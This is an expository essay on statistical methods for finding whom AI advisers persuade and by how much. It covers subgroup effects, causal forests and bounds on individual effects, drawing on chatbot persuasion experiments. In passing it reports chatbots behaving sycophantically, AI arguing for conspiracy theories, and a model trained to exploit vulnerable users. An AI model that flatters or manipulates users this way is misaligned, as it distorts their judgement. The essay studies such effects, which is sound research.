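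Group cues, which are messages about which groups support a position, are a known exception to the evidence for parallel persuasion, and Coppock excludes them. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments on messages about Covid vaccines and masks, with 85,191 survey respondents in all. Facts and official guidance, when they had any effect, moved Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts. But when people learned in October 2020 that Donald Trump endorsed a vaccine, Republicans became more willing to get it and Democrats less willing. In a population with equal numbers of each, much of that movement would cancel out in the average.

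Groups that respond by "similar amounts" can still differ somewhat. In two experiments on official mask guidance, Baxter-King and colleagues ruled out a difference between the parties of more than 5 percentage points. That is a tight limit for survey research, but a 5-point difference would be as large as the typical effect of a persuasive message.

A fixed message can also affect one group without having a detectable effect in the whole sample. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* reports an experiment in Kazakhstan in which public authorities' endorsements of the measles vaccine made parents less willing to vaccinate. The endorsements had no detectable effect across all 3,124 participants, who included people without children. The effect on parents appears to have been diluted in the full sample, but this pattern doesn't by itself prove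 that parents and non-parents responded differently.

### When the adviser says different things to different people

In the experiments on parallel persuasion, everyone in the treatment group read the same article or watched the same advertisement. An AI adviser has a different conversation with each person, and what it says depends partly on what that person has told it.

A small average can hide large effects even if people respond identically to any given argument. Suppose the case for the road charge raises everyone's support by 5 points and the case against it lowers everyone's by 5. An adviser that makes the first case to half of its users and the second to the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changed everyone's support by 5 points. This is consistent with Coppock's theory of parallel persuasion, because the effects cancel only when the adviser argues different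 sides to different users.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the most direct test of this reply, but only with the right comparison. Comparing the baseline chatbot with no chat doesn't settle much. That chatbot mostly gave people arguments for the side they already favoured, but they moved towards the other side. A fixed leaflet setting out both sides might have had the same effect, since people leaning either way could have found points in it that they had overlooked.

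Comparing the two chatbots is more informative. They differed only in the instruction to support the person's leaning. By subtracting one row of the earlier table from the other, we can see what this instruction did:

- People who were leaning up ended 0.101 standard deviations higher with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the baseline one.
- People who were leaning down ended 0.082 lower.
- With equal numbers in each group, the average difference is about 0.01.

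One change to a chatbot's instructions pushed two groups in opposite directions and left the overall average almost unchanged. An experiment that compared the two versions without recording people's leanings would have shown almost no difference. The result supports the reply, at least for modest effects over a few minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identities.

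Less evidence supports the idea that tailoring makes an adviser much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, giving the model information about the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive. But those experiments tested whether a model could argue better for a side the researchers had chosen. The same is true of an experiment described in the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, in which a model talked to more than 2,300 Americans about the 2024 presidential election. The model adapted its arguments to each person's political preferences, but it was instructed to win support for one particular candidate. Choosing better arguments for one fixed side may increase the average effect, but an adviser whose side depends on the person can move many people in opposite directions without changing the average.

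Researchers who vary which side the adviser takes, as Chen and colleagues did, can keep the effects from cancelling out if they score each answer by how much it supports that side. The design with 40 questions for one woman used the same scoring.

That solution requires the adviser to have a side. An ordinary chatbot asked about a road charge may give arguments for and against it, in proportions nobody set in advance. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't assign their chatbots a side either, and they could see the opposite effects only because they had asked people which way they were leaning before the chat.

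## Finding the people who are moved most

Conlon and Schwardmann separated people by their initial leaning, which is a simple case of subgroup estimation. The researcher compares the adviser group with the control group within each subgroup. If drivers rate the road charge at 47 on average with the adviser and at 40 without it, the adviser's average effect on drivers is 7 points. Random assignment makes this comparison fair, just as it does for the whole sample.

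### Why the characteristic has to come before the advice

The researcher should measure the characteristic before anyone talks to the adviser. Grouping people by anything the treatment could have affected may bias the result, according to *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance.

Suppose the adviser has no effect on anyone's rating of a road charge. Half the participants support the charge and would rate it at 60, and the other half oppose it and would rate it at 40. A researcher wants to know whether the adviser has more influence on people who talk to it for longer. In the adviser group, 80 per cent of supporters have a long conversation, but only 20 per cent of opponents do. The control group chats about dogs, and half of the supporters and half of the opponents have a long conversation.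 The average rating among people who had long conversations is then 56 in the adviser group and 50 in the control group. The adviser seems to have raised their support by 6 points, but the gap arises only because supporters were more likely than opponents to keep talking to it.

Trust in AI causes the same problem if researchers measure it after the chat. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against. Researchers who grouped these people by their trust after the chat would be grouping them partly by how the chat had affected them.

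Studying the people who changed sides has the same problem as counting "responders", because some of them would have switched anyway. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could change people's preferences between election candidates. In the published peer reviews, a referee asked for a closer analysis of the people who had "switched" and of the strategies that had worked on them. Lin and colleagues replied with the effects on vote choice in the randomised groups, which avoids the problem.

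### Comparing two subgroups

To find out who moves more, the researcher has to compare one subgroup effect with another. Here are some invented mean ratings:

| | Control | Adviser | Adviser's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-drivers | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Drivers | 40 | 47 | 7 |

The difference between the two effects, 5 points, is the interaction between the adviser and driving. Researchers usually estimate it with a regression. Write T = 1 for people who get the adviser and X = 1 for drivers:

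expected answer = a + b × T + c × X + d × (T × X)

In this example, a is 60, b is 2, c is −20 and d is 5. The adviser's effect is b for non-drivers and b + d for drivers, so d is the interaction.

A clear effect in one subgroup and none in another is not enough to show that the subgroups differ, though it is often mistaken for proof. If each effect in the table has a standard error of 3, the drivers' interval excludes zero and the non-drivers' does not. But the difference between the two effects (the interaction) has a standard error of 4.2 and an interval of about −3 to 13, so the effects could be equal.

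An interaction also doesn't show that driving makes people easier to influence. People weren't randomly assigned to drive, so drivers may differ in other ways that matter, such as being older or living further out.

Interactions are hard to estimate. Suppose half the participants drive. Each subgroup effect is estimated from half the people, so its standard error is √2 times that of the average effect. The interaction is the difference between the two subgroup effects, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again, making it twice that of the average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error must halve again, and the study needs 16 times as many.

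To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 2 points, a researcher needs about 4,900 people. Detecting that the adviser moves drivers by 2.5 points and others by 1.5 takes about 78,000. If only a tenth of the participants drove, detecting the same 1-point difference would take about 220,000.

The doubling appears in the American experiment by Lin and colleagues. After people talked to an AI that supported Kamala Harris, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.1. The difference in this change between Harris and Trump supporters was −0.2 points, with an interval twice as wide, from −2.0 to 1.7. Lin and colleagues correctly report no significant difference, but one camp could have moved nearly 2 points more than the other, almost as much as the average change.

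### Finding 2 per cent of people in a trial of 10,000

Very large differences are easier to detect if the researcher knows which people to examine. In the earlier example of dilution, the adviser moves 2 per cent of people by 40 points and does not move anyone else, so the average effect is 0.8 points. In a trial with 5,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the estimate of that average has a standard error of 0.5, and a typical interval runs from −0.2 to 1.8. Such a trial would miss the effect nearly two times out of three.

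Now suppose a question asked before the chat identifies exactly those 200 people, 100 in each group. The standard error among them is √(25²/100 + 25²/100), or about 3.5 points, so an effect of 40 points is easy to detect, with an interval of about 33 to 47.

Few characteristics are that exact, but a rough one may still work. The table shows what happens if the characteristic picks out a larger group that includes all 200.

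| People picked out | Average effect among them | Standard error | Effect divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (everyone) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 40 | 3.5 | 11.3 |

A characteristic shared by a tenth of participants would be enough to reveal an effect, but the researcher would see an average shift of 8 points and couldn't tell that 800 of the 1,000 people hadn't moved.

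The search fails if no measured characteristic is related to being one of the 200. The average effect is then 0.8 points in every subgroup, as in the earlier comparison of Republicans and Democrats, and the estimate for each subgroup is less precise than the estimate for the whole sample. A large enough trial would detect the 0.8-point effect, but it still wouldn't show whose answers the adviser had changed.

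### Searching without fooling oneself

A researcher who doesn't know which characteristic matters might try them all. Suppose the adviser affects everyone equally and the researcher tests 20 unrelated characteristics, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If each characteristic divides the 10,000 people in half, the largest of the 20 interactions will typically be about 2 points by chance. That is more than twice the average effect, and the researcher could probably find an explanation for it even though it isn't real.

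The simplest protection is to pre-specify a few comparisons by writing them down before seeing the results. Any other comparison is exploratory and needs a new experiment to confirm it. A researcher who wants to test all 20 can instead divide the 5 per cent threshold by 20. An interaction must then reach about 3 points instead of 2 to count as significant, and the trial needs nearly twice as many people to have the same chance of detecting a real one.

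Causal forests, which the statistician Stefan Wager and the economist Susan Athey developed, automate the search. The program tries many ways of splitting people into two groups, such as over and under 45, and chooses the split that makes the estimated effects in the two groups differ most. It then splits each group the same way until the groups are small, which produces a decision tree. A single tree depends heavily on chance, so the program grows hundreds or thousands of them from random portions of the data and averages the results. In the standard version, it uses some people's data to choose each tree's splits and other people's data to estimate the effects. The forest then gives an estimated effect for any combination of characteristics, such as a 60-year-old driver who distrusts AI.

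Researchers can check the forest on people whose data weren't used to build it. For instance, they could build it with 5,000 of the 10,000 participants, then use it to predict which tenth of the other 5,000 the adviser moved most. They would then compare the adviser and control groups among those 500 people, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the forest had found a characteristic that identified all the easily moved people, the effect among the 500 would be about 8 points. If it had found only noise, the effect would be about 0.8 points, the same as for everyone else.

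### Supporters and opponents

In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, 2,306 people talked to an AI that argued for either Harris or Donald Trump. They rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after. The two groups ended 2.9 points apart, with an interval of 2.0 to 3.7. Nobody was assigned to a neutral chat, so this gap is the swing between arguing for one candidate and arguing for the other. The swing was about 3.7 points for people one standard deviation more favourable to Trump than average, and 2.1 for people one standard deviation more favourable to Harris (p = 0.038 for the interaction).

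Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports the results separately for each candidate's supporters. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris AI, and Harris supporters moved more than 2 points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump AI. Each AI moved its own candidate's supporters less.

Without a neutral group, researchers can divide a swing into its two halves only by comparing people's later answers with their first ones. Regression to the mean distorts that comparison for people who start near either end of the scale. Lin and colleagues say it probably explains why intended turnout fell among Polish participants who had started at 100.

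Their experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs is better suited to the question because it had control groups for people with strong views. Support was measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| View before the chat | People | Comparison | Effect on support (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 99 | AI arguing for, versus control | +14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| In between | 193 | AI arguing for, versus AI arguing against | +22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
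| Strongly in favour | 209 | AI arguing against, versus control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The AI clearly moved both supporters and opponents. Opponents moved 9.3 points further, but the interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 18.6, so this is only borderline evidence that they were easier to move. Averaging the effects on the 308 people with strong views, without considering which side the AI took, gives only +1 point because effects in opposite directions again cancel out.

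Other trials also found larger effects on people who disagreed at first. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the most persuasive set-up in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* shifted opinions by 16 points on average and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

The pattern may reverse when researchers measure actions instead of opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had UK adults talk to an AI that urged them to sign a real petition, for example against facial recognition or the risk of nuclear war. Compared with a neutral chat, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effects on opinions were concentrated among people who had not already supported the petition, but the effects on behaviour were concentrated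 among prior supporters, defined in the first experiment as those who scored above 5 on a seven-point scale.

This analysis was exploratory, but the petition trials had a control group, and a further check suggested that the difference didn't arise because supporters had little room to move on the opinion scale. Plausibly, someone who already opposes facial recognition needs only encouragement to sign, while someone who doesn't may become more sympathetic and still not sign. A researcher who measured only opinions would conclude that the AI had little influence on supporters and overlook many of the people it persuaded to sign.

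### Trust, age and party

Lin and colleagues also used causal forests in Canada and Poland, and estimated the effects on held-out people. In Canada, trust in AI mattered most, with larger effects on people who trusted it more. Age mattered most in Poland, where effects were smaller on older people. In their replies to the referees, they add that effects were smaller on people who were more politically involved, and that they found no evidence of differences by gender, education or race.

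A referee objected that the researchers were discussing exploratory plots as confirmed findings, and asked them to correct for the number of tests. The published supplement labels the forests as exploratory, and the regression tables now include a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. The caution was justified, because the Canadian forest used 19 candidate characteristics and data from an experimental condition with only 766 people. The average swing in that condition was 10 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the difference in swing between two equal halves would have a standard error of about 2.6, even before the researchers set anyone aside for checking. They could easily have missed a difference of 4 or 5 points between men and women.

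Costello and colleagues fitted their forest to more people, because they combined all four of their experiments. They estimated that the swing between the AI arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against it was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. The swing was 5.4 points larger per standard deviation of trust in AI, and 4.2 points smaller for frequent users of AI. Political identification, race, religiosity and age showed no reliable association with the swing.

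Trust in AI predicts larger effects in two quite different settings, which makes it the most believable result of these searches. Age predicted the size of the effect in Poland but not here.

The gap between 17.5 and 39.1 may be due as much to differences between topics as to differences between people. Participants chose their own conspiracy theory, and the average swing was 38.7 points for theories that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for theories about Area 51. Someone in the most movable quarter might be hard to move on a different question. A swing also adds together movement in both directions, so 39 points could mean 20 one way and 19 the other, or nearly all one way.

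The forest is also subject to selection bias, because it included only conversations in which the AI had tried to persuade as instructed. GPT-5.2 did so in just 21.4 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, while the other models mostly followed their instructions. The people left in GPT-5.2's conspiracy group had probably chosen theories that it was more likely to defend, so they were no longer a random sample. The forest adjusted for the topic and the model, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

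All these AIs were told to persuade. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested six models without such instructions. They assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of the models about a policy topic or, in the control group, about travel. Across 65 policy proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, where a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material and discusses it in small groups. This held for subgroups defined by party and by initial attitude.

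The average gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed after the AI conversations (+0.03 on a scale from 0 to 10, p = 0.71), whereas it had narrowed by 0.31 in the polls. The overall spread of opinions grew by about 0.1, but this was not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why the AI conversations didn't bring people's opinions closer together, though they didn't test this.

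The stable gap is some evidence that ordinary chatbots don't push the parties apart, but we can learn little from it about a small, easily moved minority within each party. Party may also be the wrong characteristic to group people by, since the effects in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were opposite for people who leaned different ways on the same decision.

### Running the adviser again instead of the person

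A researcher can start a new conversation with the adviser as often as they like, but can't return a person to the moment before they got advice. If the adviser keeps no memory between conversations, one conversation won't affect the next, so the researcher can send it the same question under many user profiles and compare the answers.

For example, the researcher might write two versions of a question about the road charge, identical except that the user mentions driving to work in one and cycling in the other. Because the adviser can answer the same message differently each time, the researcher sends each version 200 times. If 70 per cent of the replies to the cyclist support the charge and 50 per cent of the replies to the driver do, the difference is 20 percentage points, with an interval of about 11 to 29. A few thousand more replies would narrow the interval and cost little. The researcher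 can then change other details, such as the user's age or signs of loneliness.

Testing with user profiles could have exposed the model that Williams and colleagues trained on exploitable users, but only if the profiles included the details the model responded to. Someone who varied only age and party might have missed the pattern. Real users also reveal things about themselves gradually, so single-message tests can miss differences that appear only after several exchanges.

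A difference in the replies shows that the adviser treats people differently, but not that it changes anyone's conclusion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Poland, Lin and colleagues included a condition in which they told the AI not to personalise its arguments. The swing was 1.6 points smaller than with personalisation, but the interval runs from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 larger. Different treatment can also be harmless, as when an adviser tells a disabled driver about an exemption. Identical replies can affect two people very differently, and no test of the adviser alone would detect this.

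The two methods work well together. If mentioning loneliness changes the adviser's replies, the researcher can choose loneliness in advance as the characteristic to examine in a randomised trial. Everyone, including the control group, would write their opening message before the computer assigns them to a group. The researcher could then test one comparison, between lonely people who got the adviser and lonely people who didn't, instead of searching through hundreds.

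## What experimental data cannot determine about individual effects

Every subgroup effect is an average, even for a group as narrow as lonely drivers over 60. To find out how much the effect varies within the subgroup, a researcher would need to know how each person would answer both with and without the adviser, and no trial shows both.

In world A from the earlier table, the adviser raises six people's answers by 2 points each. A hypothetical world D has the same unassisted answers and the same assisted answers, but matched in reverse order.

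| Unassisted answer | World A | World D |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 (+2) | 72 (+42) |
| 40 | 42 (+2) | 62 (+22) |
| 50 | 52 (+2) | 52 (+2) |
| 50 | 52 (+2) | 52 (+2) |
| 60 | 62 (+2) | 42 (−18) |
| 70 | 72 (+2) | 32 (−38) |

The average effect is +2 in both worlds. A control group shows the distribution of unassisted answers, and an adviser group shows the distribution of assisted answers. Each distribution is the same in both worlds, so a trial of any size would give the same results in either. Worlds B and C are easier to tell from world A because their assisted answers differ from A's. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994) showed that even an ideal experiment generally determines only a programme's mean effect, not the median effect or the distribution of effects.

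World D is far-fetched, since we don't expect an adviser to turn the strongest opponents of a road charge into its strongest supporters and vice versa. But that expectation comes from our beliefs about people, and nothing in the data rules World D out. A researcher can either calculate bounds without assuming anything about how the answers pair up, or add an assumption that narrows those bounds.

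### Bounds for a yes/no view

Suppose 40 per cent of the control group endorse a claim, such as that the charge would reduce traffic, and 45 per cent of the adviser group do. Everyone belongs to one of four types:

| | Would endorse it with the adviser | Would reject it with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **Would endorse it alone** | a: endorses either way | b: moved away from the claim |
| **Would reject it alone** | c: moved towards the claim | d: rejects either way |

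The control group shows that a + b = 40 per cent, and the adviser group shows that a + c = 45 per cent. Subtracting gives c − b = 5, so the share moved towards the claim is 5 points larger than the share moved away. The data say nothing more about b, except that it can't be below 0 or above the 40 per cent who would endorse the claim alone. Therefore:

- The adviser moved between 0 and 40 per cent of people away from the claim.
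- It moved between 5 and 45 per cent towards it.
- In total, it changed the answers of between 5 and 85 per cent.

At the upper end, everyone who would have endorsed the claim alone rejects it after advice, and three-quarters of the others endorse it.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the general formulas. Write μ₀ for the share who endorse the claim without the adviser and μ₁ for the share who endorse it with the adviser:

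lowest share moved away = max(0, μ₀ − μ₁)

highest share moved away = min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁)

The term 1 − μ₁ appears because people who moved away must be among those who reject the claim after advice. These bounds are sharp, meaning the data are compatible with every value between them.

More participants would make the two percentages more precise. With 1,000 people in each group, the 5-point difference has a confidence interval of about 0.7 to 9.3. With a million in each group, that uncertainty would almost disappear, but the share of people moved away could still be anything from 0 to 40 per cent.

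Bounds from real experiments can be just as wide. Djebbari and Smith (2008), in *Heterogeneous impacts in PROGRESA*, studied a Mexican programme that paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. Among boys aged 8 to 11, the share who would attend school only with the programme could be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent, and the share who would attend only without it could be anywhere from almost zero to 38 per cent.

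### How characteristics narrow the bounds

A characteristic measured before the advice can help. Suppose one splits people into two equal halves, and the adviser has opposite effects on them:

| Group | Endorse it alone | Endorse it with the adviser | Share moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 20% | 50% | 0 to 20% |
| Second half | 60% | 40% | 20 to 60% |
| Everyone | 40% | 45% | 10 to 40% |

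The bounds in the last row are averages of the bounds for the two halves. The adviser must have moved at least 10 per cent of people away from the claim, although endorsement rose overall. It must also have moved at least 15 per cent towards the claim, so it changed at least a quarter of all answers. The upper bound on the share moved away is still 40 per cent.

In general, a researcher applies Kallus's formulas within each group and averages the results over the population:

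lowest share moved away = average of max(0, μ₀(X) − μ₁(X))

highest share moved away = average of min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))

Here X is the characteristic, and μ₀(X) and μ₁(X) are the shares endorsing the claim among people with that characteristic. The lower bound improves only if the average effect is positive in some groups and negative in others. The upper bound improves only if μ₀(X) + μ₁(X) is below 100 per cent in some groups and above it in others. In the example these sums are 70 and 100 per cent, so the upper bound doesn't change.

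Splitting people by their first answer would probably lower the upper bound more. Suppose that endorsement rises from 10 to 15 per cent among the half who initially rejected the claim, and from 70 to 75 per cent among the half who initially endorsed it. At most 10 per cent of the first half and 25 per cent of the second can have moved away from the claim, so the upper bound falls from 40 to 17.5 per cent. The lower bound remains zero because both halves moved towards the claim on average.

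To narrow the range to a single value, the researcher would have to find characteristics such that everyone who shares them gives the same answer in at least one of the two conditions, but people's opinions are rarely that predictable.

Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Switching from private to public job counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. When the analysis ignored participants' characteristics, the switch could have harmed nobody. When it included them, the lower bound on the share harmed was above zero, so some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public. The data still couldn't identify these people.

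### Bounds for answers on a scale

*Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2010) describes similar bounds for numerical outcomes, and *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) later amended the formulas. Suppose ratings of the road charge follow a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 25 and means of 50 and 52. The share of people whose rating the adviser raised by 10 points or more could then be anywhere from 0 to 87 per cent, and the share whose rating it lowered by at least that much could be anywhere from 0 to 81 per cent.

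The 87 per cent figure comes from shifting the control group's whole distribution up by 10 points. The shifted distribution overlaps with 87 per cent of the adviser group's distribution, so 87 per cent of people could have moved up by exactly 10 points. The remaining 13 per cent would then have to fall by about 53 points on average for the overall effect to be 2 points. That is hard to believe of any adviser, but it is consistent with both distributions.

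DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, calculated such bounds for an experiment in Mexico City. Requiring some borrowers to repay their loans in monthly instalments lowered their financial costs by 19 per cent on average. Measuring costs as a share of the loan, they found that the requirement raised costs for at least 4 per cent of borrowers and at most 72 per cent.

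DiTraglia and colleagues also used a causal forest to look for groups whose costs rose. Among borrowers who would not have chosen instalments, only about 1 per cent had characteristics for which the estimated average effect was harmful. They correctly warn that this doesn't mean 99 per cent of these borrowers would save money, because individual effects can vary among people with the same characteristics.

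### How much the effects could vary

Researchers can also put bounds on the standard deviation of the individual effects. Since the assisted answer is the unassisted answer plus the effect:

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(effect) + 2 Cov(Y(0), effect)

Var is the variance, or squared standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the adviser tends to raise high unassisted answers more than low ones, and negative if it does the opposite. The trial reveals the first two variances but neither of the last two terms.

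If both groups have a standard deviation of 25, the last two terms must cancel. One possibility is that both are zero, so that everyone moved by the same amount. At the other extreme, the two answers have a correlation of −1 and the effects have a standard deviation of 50. In general, if r is the correlation between a person's unassisted and assisted answers:

standard deviation of effects = 25 × √(2 × (1 − r))

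Djebbari and Smith found that the standard deviation of the Mexican programme's effects on household consumption per person in November 1998 was between 12 and 261 pesos. The average effect was about 5 pesos.

Recording a first answer from each person lowers the upper bound on how much individual effects vary. Suppose first answers have a correlation of 0.8 with later answers in both the control group and the adviser group, and later answers in each group again have a standard deviation of 25. The difference between the later answers predicted for the two conditions is then the same for everyone, so the predictions don't add to the variation in effects. Later answers vary around their predictions with a standard deviation of 15 in each condition. The difference between a person's two deviations can have a standard deviation of at most 30, which is the new upper bound. With a correlation of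 0.9, it would be about 22.

This calculation assumes nothing about how the two later answers pair up, but it assumes that asking for a first answer hasn't changed the adviser's effect. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) also uses repeated measurements to study job loss, and adds assumptions that can tighten the bounds much further.

First answers raise the lower bound on the variation in individual effects only if they predict who moves more. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (Ding, Feller and Miratrix, 2016) divides this variation into a part that measured characteristics explain and a remainder that researchers can only bound. The explained part sets a minimum for the total. If half the participants are drivers and move by 7 points on average, while the others move by 2 on average, the individual effects must have a standard deviation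 of at least 2.5.

### Why equal spread doesn't prove equal effects

The two groups' answers will be equally spread out if the adviser moves everyone by the same amount, but this can also happen when people move by different amounts. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 without the adviser. The adviser pulls each person a tenth of the way towards 50, which narrows the spread, and also moves people up or down by varying amounts unrelated to their views, which widens it. If those amounts have a standard deviation of about 11, the two effects cancel and the spread stays at 25.

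Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, compared how much patients' improvement varied on antidepressants and on placebo in 169 trials with 58,687 patients. The average benefit of the drugs was only about 2 points on a common depression scale, but some doctors suspect that a minority of patients benefit greatly. The spread of improvement was only about 1 per cent larger with the drugs than with placebo.

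Volkmann and colleagues consider large differences in the drugs' effects between patients unlikely, though they can't rule them out. Improvement on placebo had a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If the drugs' effects had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, improvement would vary equally in the drug and placebo groups only with a correlation of about −0.4 between a patient's improvement on placebo and the drug's effect on that patient.

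An adviser that argues for one side is quite likely to produce a negative correlation of this kind. People who would support the charge even without the adviser have less room to move up the scale, and several of the trials described earlier found larger effects on people who initially disagreed. Equal spread is therefore weaker evidence of uniform effects than it might appear.

Large effects on a few people also change the spread very little. In the earlier case, moving a random 2 per cent of people by 40 points raised the standard deviation only from 25 to 25.6. Those effects have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 × 40², or about 31, which is small compared with the original variance of 625. If those people would have averaged 30 without the adviser, when the population averages 50, the spread doesn't increase, because the negative covariance between the effects and the outcomes without the adviser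 subtracts 32 from the variance and cancels the 31.

If the adviser group's spread clearly differs from the control group's and nothing else caused the difference, the effects can't all be equal. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* lists uneven dropout and properties of the measurement among the other possible causes, and recommends treating a difference in spread as screening evidence.

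### Assuming that the two answers are positively related

In *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997) found that bounds without further assumptions were "not very informative", and tried several assumptions to supplement them. One of the mildest is that people who would endorse a claim alone are at least as likely as others to endorse it with the adviser. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, show how far this narrows the bounds. For a yes/no view with correlation r between the two answers:

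share moved away = μ₀(1 − μ₁) − r × √(μ₀(1 − μ₀)μ₁(1 − μ₁))

When endorsement rises from 40 to 45 per cent, this is roughly 0.22 − 0.24r.

| Correlation between the two answers | Moved away | Moved towards | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.74 (lowest possible) | 40% | 45% | 85% |
| 0 | 22% | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 0.90 (highest possible) | 0% | 5% | 5% |

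If the correlation isn't negative, at most 22 per cent of people moved away from the claim, rather than at most 40 per cent. If the correlation is also no higher than 0.8, at least 2.5 per cent moved away, even though the average effect is positive.

A positive correlation is plausible for most opinions, because someone's values and circumstances affect both answers. People's first answers can provide evidence of this correlation, and sometimes prove it. In the example where first answers split people into halves, the data alone showed that at most 17.5 per cent were moved away. This is below the 22 per cent expected with no correlation, so the correlation must be positive. If the researcher also assumes that the correlation isn't negative within either half, the limit falls to 13 per cent.

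The same shortcut can fail when there are more than two possible answers. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (Mandel and Rodan, 2026) studies ordered categories, such as those from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In one of its examples, which has three categories, people with higher untreated outcomes tend to have higher treated outcomes. Treatment lowers nearly everyone's outcome, but a researcher who treated unrelated outcomes as the worst case would conclude that it lowered the outcomes of at most about 88 per cent of people.

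### Assuming that nobody moves away from the advice

This assumption is called monotonicity. In the yes/no example, it means that no one is moved away from the claim and exactly 5 per cent of people are moved towards it. On a scale, monotonicity rules out worlds C and D but not world A or world B, where one person accounts for the whole average.

A trial can refute monotonicity, the assumption that the adviser moves no one away from the claim, but it cannot prove it. If endorsement falls from 60 to 40 per cent in any group, some people in that group must have moved away. When answers are given on a scale, the share of people answering above any given number must be at least as large in the adviser group as in the control group if monotonicity holds, apart from sampling error. But some people can move away even when every group's average moves towards the claim.

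The evidence that backfire is rare supports monotonicity for a fixed message, but that evidence concerns group averages. The design in which each person answers many questions could provide stronger evidence. If each participant answered 200 questions with the adviser and 200 alone, a clearly negative average effect on any participant would refute monotonicity. Finding no such effect would make monotonicity more credible, but it would not show that nobody moved away from the adviser's position on a particular question.

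I wouldn't assume monotonicity for an ordinary chatbot that hasn't been told which side to argue, given the opposite effects in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

### Assuming that people keep their rank

Rank preservation means that people ranked by their support would be in the same order with the adviser as without it. The researcher can then sort each group's answers from lowest to highest and subtract the answers at each rank. If both distributions have the same shape and their means are 50 and 52, every effect must be 2 points.

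The method gives the wrong effects for world C. Sorted, the unassisted answers are 30, 40, 50, 50, 60 and 70, and the assisted answers are 42, 42, 42, 52, 62 and 72. Subtracting the first list from the second gives one effect of +12, one of −8 and four of +2, but the adviser raised three people's answers by 12 points and lowered the other three by 8.

Fan and Park explain that pairing the two lists by rank gives the smallest possible variation in effects. It is therefore a poor starting point for finding out whether a small average effect hides strong steering. In the pawnshop experiment, this assumption implies that about 90 per cent of borrowers saved money, whereas the bounds without it guarantee only that at least 28 per cent did.

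The assumption that people keep their rank is most believable when the adviser's effects are small compared with the existing differences between people. If it holds, the top quarter of answers in the adviser group should come from the same kinds of people as the top quarter in the control group, and likewise for the other quarters. Researchers could test this by comparing the first answers, age or trust in AI of people in matching quarters.

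Djebbari and Smith ran 84 such comparisons on the Mexican data from 1999. They found 28 significant differences, compared with the eight or nine expected by chance if the comparisons were independent. Households with more young children, for example, appeared to have moved up the ranking because of the programme. Some of these differences may have come from imbalances between the treatment and control villages. Even a finding of no differences would have been only weak support for rank preservation, because people with the same measured characteristics can still swap places.

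## Judging whether the adviser changed one particular person's mind

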